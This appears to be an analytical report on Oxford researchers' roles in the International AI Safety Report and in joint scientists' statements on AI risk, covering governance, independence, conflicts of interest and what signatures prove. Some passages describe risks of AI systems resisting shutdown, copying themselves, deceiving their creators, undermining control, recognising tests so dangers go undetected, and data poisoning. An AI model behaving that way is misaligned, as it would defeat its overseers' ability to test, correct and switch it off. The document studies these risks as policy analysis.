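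Margetts is the only Oxford academic to have worked on every edition. Her research with Kobi Hackenburg on AI and political opinion falls within one of the report's subjects, influence and manipulation. Hackenburg was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. The list of reviewers doesn't show who commented on which section, so readers can't tell whether either of them commented on the treatment of their own work. A review of this evidence would be odd if it avoided the people who produced much of it, and IPCC authors also assess research in their own fields.

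The January 2025 edition lists Garfinkel under Oxford, although he is better known as the director of GovAI, which is no longer part of the university. The same edition lists another writer, Sam Manning, under GovAI, so Garfinkel may have held both affiliations at the time. The 2026 edition lists him as a reviewer without an affiliation, so he can be counted as a past Oxford contributor but not confirmed as a current one.

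Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is on none of the five lists, but he works with people who are. In July 2026 he co-wrote a briefing, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), with Bengio and two members of the report's secretariat. They called for a more durable secretariat for the international AI summits.

Gal and Summerfield are not on the lists either. None of the Oxford academics who directed research at the Institute worked on the report, though Bucknall and Hackenburg, who did work on it, have also worked with the Institute.

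According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even those of Bengio.

### Sören Mindermann

Sören Mindermann, a former doctoral student of Gal's, was the report's most influential contributor with an Oxford background. He was the scientific lead for both the interim version and the first full edition, and in January 2025 he was the contact for questions about the content. Both editions list his affiliation as Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded, rather than Oxford.

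His role then shrank. The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists him as an independent researcher and "Interim Lead 2026". The 2026 edition lists him as scientific adviser to the chair, again under Mila, and notes that the appointment covered the planning phase from February to July 2025 and that he was a consultant afterwards. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers by then.

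Mindermann has continued this kind of work, and he and Stephen Casper, another of the report's writers, were lead writers of Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a separate joint text on AI safety. It's unclear whether he has a formal affiliation with Oxford now. If he is a research affiliate, that would be a looser tie than a job and would not make him a member of the university's staff.

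Mindermann, a former student of Gal's, led the scientific work on the report while Gal was one of the Institute's early research directors. The Institute also hosted the report's secretariat. Bengio, not the Institute, had the power to appoint Mindermann, and no source suggests that Gal was involved. Mindermann's later research on AI safety would have been reason enough to choose him.

### How fast AI will improve

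The authors acknowledged in both 2024 and 2025 that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". One of their largest disagreements was over how quickly AI would keep improving. Governments have time to collect evidence before they act if progress is about to slow, but the evidence may arrive too late if progress speeds up.

The contributors include people with sharply different views on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser since the January 2025 edition, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan, also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did.

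In the interim report, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was "possible or likely". They didn't say how many experts held each view or which view had better evidence.

The writers finished the next edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note under his own name. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had thought out of reach until recently. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but added that nobody outside the company yet knew how useful the model would be in practice.

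A signed note was sensible because the other contributors hadn't fully reviewed the new results, and it made clear that the judgement was Bengio's. The report's authors disagreed about speed, and the note also let Bengio put his own view at the front, which no one else on the team could do.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current trends were consistent with continued improvement up to 2030, but they now described three plausible courses instead of rival camps. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because developers ran short of data or energy; continue at its present rate; or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

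This version is more useful in one way, because it gives reasons that readers can check. A minister can ask, for example, whether data centres are running short of electricity. However, a writer who gave dramatic acceleration a 10% chance and one who gave it 60% could both call it "plausible", yet they would want very different policies. The team tried to address this by including more specific scenarios and forecasts, using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

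### Who can put a disagreement on record

Under the published rules, only panel members have a right to have their dissent noted. Everyone from Oxford has instead been a writer, senior adviser or reviewer. An Oxford writer who lost an argument over the text could publish their own view elsewhere, take their name off the report or ask Bengio to reconsider.

One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right in 2024. He thought the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative" and could make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and public information, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

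His objections take up less than a page near the end, but they are specific and appear under his name. The rules worked as intended. The two later full editions list no section for differing views in their tables of contents. The panel may have had no objections left, or members may have settled their objections in private or in footnotes.

Seoighe got only part of what he asked for. The January 2025 edition still covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and no longer covered those four in the same way. It left wider concerns, including human rights and fairness, mainly to others such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. It did cover risks to human autonomy and how society could become more resilient.

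The report's new scope resembles the Institute's. A year earlier, Kyle had told MPs that the Institute would not focus on bias. There is no evidence that ministers asked for the same change to the report. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation and avoided repeating the UN's work. The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the same summit as the report, had already singled out risks at the frontier of AI.

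### What a government secretariat can influence

Bengio has twice said it was important to him that the UK government agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The 2026 report says its authors "jointly had full discretion" over its content. Both statements are about independence from governments, and Bengio still has the final decision within the team.

The 2024 rules protect the report from government influence indirectly, by giving the chair every final decision and by keeping the report neutral on policy. They don't explicitly ban governments from trying to influence the text, or set out who can remove the chair or on what grounds.

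The secretariat has no vote but has considerable practical influence. It manages the recruitment of writers and advises Bengio on whom to choose. It also leads the formation of the panel, passes on the panel's comments and advises him on making the report suitable for policymakers. Bengio might never hear of a candidate the secretariat didn't suggest. Advice on how to write for ministers could easily become advice on what ministers would like to read, even if the official only wanted a clearer summary.

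Mila shares the secretariat's work, which is a partial safeguard. In January 2025 the secretariat had eight people from the Institute and two from Mila. By February 2026 it had nine from the Institute and five from Mila. Bengio therefore has more of his own staff there, but most of the secretariat still works for the British government.

The UK also owns the report's copyright, and the address for enquiries was at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Since the January 2025 edition, the British nominee on the panel has been the department's chief scientific adviser rather than the government's. A British minister has written a foreword to each of the three main editions, alongside a minister from South Korea, France or India. In the 2026 foreword, Narayan praised the Institute.

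Institute scientists have also commented on the text. The interim report acknowledges the Institute's feedback, and the first full edition acknowledges Irving by name. In May 2024 the Institute listed the interim report as "Product 3" in an account of its own work, after its testing software. That description was careless, because the report's value depended on its not being a government product. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the secretariat's job more narrowly, as "operational support".

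Bengio also has ties to the Institute: he sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board in 2023 and advises the Institute's Alignment Project. But he doesn't depend on the British government for his salary or reputation, and he is famous enough that resigning in protest would draw attention. That probably protects the text better than anything in the rules, but the protection would end if he left.

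The text offers some evidence of independence from the Institute. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that reliable testing before release had become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. The Institute is best known for such testing, so a secretariat determined to protect its employer would have tried to soften that finding. This evidence is not very strong, since the Institute's own staff have described similar problems and could use them to argue for more money.

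A finding that contradicted British policy would be a clearer test, but the report makes no policy recommendations, so its authors rarely need to say that ministers are wrong. This rule keeps governments from fighting over the text. It also means that a smooth relationship between the authors and the British government is little evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

### Contributors' interests

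The 2024 rules require the report to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing". The contributor lists partly meet this requirement by giving affiliations, and they also record some job changes. For example, the interim report notes that Paul Christiano gave his advice before he joined the American AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before she joined Meta.

The contributor list gives people's affiliations but not their consultancy work, shares or research funding. It lists Bucknall only under Oxford, although he had also advised the Institute at some point. None of the three main editions has a declaration of interests in its table of contents. The IPCC requires its authors to fill in a disclosure form, though it doesn't publish the forms. Bengio's team may collect similar information privately.

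Bengio kept companies out of the interim report entirely "to avoid conflicts of interest", then invited them to submit evidence on the grounds that they had driven most of the recent advances. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Reviewers can only comment, and companies know things about their models that academics don't, but the published report doesn't show what changes the companies requested.

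The authors also put an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors from such companies. More reviews could copy this simple device, though it doesn't cover research by the Institute or preprints on which company researchers are in the minority.

Both gaps matter for a finding that involves Oxford. The November 2025 update in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) highlights the data-poisoning result that Davies and Gal obtained with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. The result was important and deserved its place, but the update cites it without an asterisk, so a reader would have to look up the paper to learn that people from the Institute and an AI company helped write it.

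### Proposals for a permanent home

Oxford researchers helped make some of the earliest suggestions for moving the report out of the British government. In August 2024 they and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. They wanted independent scientists to keep producing a yearly report on advanced AI, much as Bengio was doing, but with more countries, a wider range of sources and a permanent institution behind it. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and scientific organisations as possible hosts.

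They were wary of giving the job to the UN, which they thought should run a separate and broader assessment. If one organisation did both, the narrower report might lose the speed, focus and independence it needed. The network of safety institutes would avoid that problem, but it would replace one government host with several, which would dilute British influence without making the report independent of governments.

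The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend the UN panel's reports if two-thirds of the council's members approved each change. Dissenters could add notes. The aim was to win political support. Under Bengio's rules for the International AI Safety Report, that report's panel cannot change a sentence without his consent, even by a unanimous vote.

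The UN panel now exists, and Bengio co-chairs it, according to Mila. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the first report left unclear how the panel understood, secured and demonstrated its independence. Their complaint was not about the International AI Safety Report, which has at least published who decides what. But Bengio chairs that report too, which makes it harder for either review to serve as a check on the other.

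Bengio tries to keep his role as chair separate from his work as a researcher. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. The magazine noted that he was speaking as a researcher. Readers may forget the distinction, particularly as he also said that the slow progress on managing risks put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

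The UK has promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host, according to the UK government (2025). Neither the government nor Bengio appears to have announced a host since, or a date for a third full edition. If the secretariat moved with the rest of the Institute, it is now part of the Cabinet Office.

The rules may also be out of date. They applied only to the first report and had to be reviewed before any further one. The update log of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page recorded only a new list of panel members in July 2025, when planning for the second edition was almost over. Bengio's team may have revised the rules without publishing them there. A new host would have to write its own rules anyway, and could require public declarations of interests and let writers, as well as governments'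 nominees, record their dissent.

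## Oxford signatories of joint statements by scientists

Scientists who write for the International AI Safety Report help describe what researchers know, without endorsing every sentence. Bengio calls the 2026 edition an evidence base for important decisions, which he leaves to governments. Scientists who sign a consensus statement, by contrast, jointly declare what they agree on and usually commit themselves to policies as well as facts. The organisers choose whom to ask, and people who disagree can decline.

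Oxford academics have put their names to three joint efforts by scientists since 2023: a paper in *Science* on extreme risks, the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

### The paper on extreme risks

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned that governments and companies were unprepared for much more capable AI. A first version came out in October 2023, and *Science* published the final one on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI summit opened in Seoul. Four of the 25 authors listed Oxford as an affiliation: Philip Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. Mindermann also led the scientific work on the first International AI Safety Report.

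They argue that even a careful developer could produce a system with goals that nobody intended, because training rewards behaviour that only approximates what the developer wants and can't cover every situation the system will meet. If the system could also act by itself, it might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself onto other computers so that nobody could switch it off. They think people could lose control even if no system did this, because companies and armies that let AI make decisions quickly and cheaply might outcompete those that kept paying people to check its decisions.

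Readers can check some of the supporting figures, such as the estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The forecast is less precise, because the authors ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical areas within the current decade or the next, without saying how likely they think this is.

Their demands are much more specific. They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want regulators to make developers open frontier models, including their internal workings, to outside auditors from the start of development. Developers would have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits, and governments would be ready to license the most capable future systems or halt work on them. They also criticised reliance on voluntary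 tests shortly before release, which is largely how the Institute's staff work. The Institute has none of the powers they want regulators and governments to have.

They also proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed. People who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it could both support such rules, since the sceptics would expect them to impose very little burden. This helps explain how 25 people could support the same policy without agreeing on how fast AI would progress.

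Bengio and colleagues don't say who drafted the text. Brauner and Mindermann are listed last, each with an asterisk, which often marks the people who shared the main work on a scientific paper or who answer questions about it. Brauner was therefore probably an organiser as well as a signatory, though the paper doesn't confirm this. He worked in Oxford's computer science department and also listed RAND, an American research organisation, as an affiliation.

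Brauner and Torr commented on the paper in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). Torr, a professor of engineering, wanted governments to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". Brauner compared AI with spaceflight and nuclear weapons, which had gone from science fiction to reality within years, and said people had to prepare for AI systems that might try to outsmart them.

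The press release described the authors as 25 of the world's leading AI scientists, although they included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It also claimed that no group of experts so large and international had previously agreed on priorities for policymakers. That was doubtful by May 2024, because 25 people from several countries, eight of whom also co-wrote this paper, had signed a statement in Beijing two months earlier. The claim is easier to defend as of the date of the paper's first version.

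### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Beijing statement came from a series of meetings that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in 2023 to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

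The organisers call the meeting "IDAIS-Oxford" because it took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The name exaggerates the university's role. The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists no signatory of the meeting's statement with an Oxford affiliation. The website dates the event to 31 October, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October. The later date may be when the organisers published the statement, just before the Bletchley summit. The signatories called for coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks but gave little detail.

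The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The two signatories from Oxford were Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord said he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety at the meeting, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

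Some of the wording, however, left room for disagreement. One red line forbids systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design such weapons, but it sets no measurable threshold, so two signatories could disagree about whether a particular model had crossed it.

Trager signed another statement in Venice that September. The scientists called for international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies and for more research on how to verify safety claims. Developers would also have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, records that the signatories also asked states to encourage AI safety institutes. Futurism complained that the statement was strong on remedies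 but vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That criticism is fair if the statement is read by itself, though the Beijing text had described some of the risks six months earlier.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists made the stronger factual claim that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. Trager took part in the meeting. The website marks only one person as a signatory for Shanghai, so its list is incomplete and doesn't show whether he signed.

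"Propensity" was the contentious word, because Summerfield and his colleagues at the Institute questioned much of the evidence for such a propensity in their paper on scheming that year. A review of evidence could have set out both positions, but signatories had to accept the word or persuade the others to change it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative played a larger part in the fifth meeting, which it hosted with the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that supports the series. The scientists met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Hosting the meeting doesn't by itself make Trager or his colleagues signatories.

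In the London statement, the scientists predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain "certain state-level" cyberattack abilities. Few consensus statements contain a prediction that can be checked so soon, although that phrase could mean many things. The signatories wanted the rules on testing before release put into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They therefore thought the Institute's voluntary arrangement for testing models was not enough.

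The signatories also recommended filtering dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models, a method that EleutherAI, Oxford and the Institute had tested in 2025. They thought filtering might slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but would not be a lasting solution on its own, which matches the limits that the 2025 team reported.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is narrower. It sets out which technical problems researchers should work on and leaves out policy research. It sorts these problems into three groups: assessing the risks of an AI system, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it once it is in use. Its priorities include secure facilities where outsiders could examine a model without being able to steal it, and better ways to measure risk.

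An eight-member planning committee wrote a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report and the research agendas of other organisations, including the Institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The organisers revised the text several times in response to comments and tried to keep the points most participants agreed on.

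Song and colleagues list the participants as contributors who took part "in their individual capacities". This commits the participants less than a signature would. One of them could have commented on the draft, objected unsuccessfully to one of the priorities and still appeared on the list.

Trager and Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher, were the best-known Oxford contributors. James Petrie listed affiliations with both Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Miro Plueckebaum listed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a Singapore organisation.

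A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It added a fourth group of problems, how society can withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Barez and Petrie contributed again, joined by Ben Bucknall. The paper also cites Bucknall's research for one of its central ideas, that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without much harm to their own interests, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

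The 2026 authors call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but it includes a judgement about policy. Without naming a particular law, they wrote that better methods would achieve little unless developers had stronger incentives to use them and someone held them accountable.

| Person | Paper on extreme risks | International Dialogues, 2023–24 | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
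| Jan Brauner | Author | Not listed | Not listed |
| Philip Torr | Author | Not listed | Not listed |
| Atılım Güneş Baydin | Author | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sören Mindermann | Author | Not listed | Writer in 2025 and 2026, under other affiliations |
| Robert Trager | Not listed | Signed in Beijing and Venice | Contributor in 2025 |
| Toby Ord | Not listed | Signed in Beijing | Not listed |
| Fazl Barez | Not listed | Not listed | Contributor in 2025 and 2026 |
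| James Petrie | Not listed | Not listed | Contributor in 2025 and 2026 |
| Miro Plueckebaum | Not listed | Not listed | Contributor in 2025 and 2026, the second time without Oxford |
| Ben Bucknall | Not listed | Not listed | Contributor in 2026 |

### Why Institute scientists are mostly missing

Gal, Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Davies did not co-write the *Science* paper or contribute to either Singapore text, and they are not listed as signatories of the Dialogues. Three other members of the Institute's staff, Freya Hempleman, Martin Soto and Tammy Masterson, contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025, and Kat Lyness did so in 2026.

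The limits on campaigning by civil servants could explain this pattern, since they would make it hard for a research director to sign a demand for licensing. Helping to write a list of research problems is much less risky for a civil servant. But Gal's and Summerfield's names could be missing for other reasons. The organisers may not have invited them, or either of them may have disagreed with the text.

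David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, is a partial exception. He co-wrote the *Science* paper, in which Bengio and colleagues disclose that he had been a research director for the Taskforce in 2023. The first version appeared that October, so he may have worked on the paper while he was with the Taskforce. He was there only briefly, which probably made it easier for him to take a public position.

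Other governments seem to give academics in such posts more freedom to sign. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute and is also a professor at Nanyang Technological University, signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. His dual post is much like those in Britain, so combining government and academic roles doesn't in itself prevent someone from signing. How freely such a person can speak depends on the government and the terms of the job.

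### What signatures can prove

These texts are good evidence that concern about extreme risks is not a fringe opinion. Hinton, Bengio and Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, put their reputations behind specific claims. The Beijing signatories also included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Their agreement is more impressive because the red lines could restrict the companies they worked for. Chinese and American scientists have repeatedly signed the same texts, although they have few political reasons to do so.

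It's much harder to infer that most experts agree, because the organisers chose whom to invite and those people then chose whether to sign. Suppose that 10,000 people do research on AI. If only 5% of them agreed with a statement, its organisers would still have 500 people to choose from and could probably find 25 eminent ones to sign it. They could easily find 25 if 90% agreed, and the signatures would look the same, so a reader couldn't tell from them which was true.

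Yann LeCun, a critic of AI safety research, shared his Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but is on none of these lists. Someone reading only the statements could easily think that the three prizewinners agreed. Arvind Narayanan, who expects slower change than many of the signatories, is also absent from the lists. The International AI Safety Report can include him as an adviser because that role doesn't commit him to its conclusions. Ord's "remarkable agreement" in Beijing was likewise among people who had accepted an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI.

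In their "consensus paper", Bengio and colleagues reported what 25 people agreed on. In the abstract, they acknowledged a lack of consensus in the field on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

The statements are not independent findings, because some of the same people were restating their views in several of them. Of the eight people who planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus, six had co-written the *Science* paper and a seventh, Max Tegmark, had signed the first Dialogue's statement. Many signatories of a separate call for red lines in 2025 had also signed the Beijing statement, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

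The Oxford names overlap much less. Mindermann is the only one of the paper's Oxford authors who appears in the other texts, and Trager is the only Oxford academic listed for both the Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus. So more people at Oxford share these concerns than appear on any one list. But the university employs many other AI researchers, and the lists don't show how many of them would refuse to sign.

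A signature also doesn't show which parts of a statement the signatory agrees with. A scientist might think loss of control is a serious risk but doubt that companies should spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, and sign anyway because the rest of the text seemed important. People who study AI safety could also benefit from the spending they call for. Torr, for instance, later won one of the Institute's grants with two Oxford colleagues. Researchers in every field ask for more money, and this is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but the case for spending more should rest on the evidence of risk, not on how many researchers want it.

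A survey could separate these questions. The organisers could ask a random sample of people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences how likely they thought particular outcomes were, and then ask separately about licensing, compulsory access for auditors and the one-third spending target. The answers would show how many people disagreed or didn't know, which a list of signatures doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts for forecasts of this kind.

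Surveys have selection problems too, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. Small changes in wording can also alter the answers. Many machine-learning researchers have never studied how AI systems might escape human control, so their average opinion isn't necessarily better than that of a smaller group who have. Reporting specialists' answers separately would help, provided the specialists included critics such as LeCun.

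The organisers of joint statements could easily make them more informative by publishing how many people they invited, how many declined, and which passages those people objected to, without naming anyone. Twenty-five signatures would be much stronger evidence of agreement if the organisers had invited 30 people than if they had invited 300.
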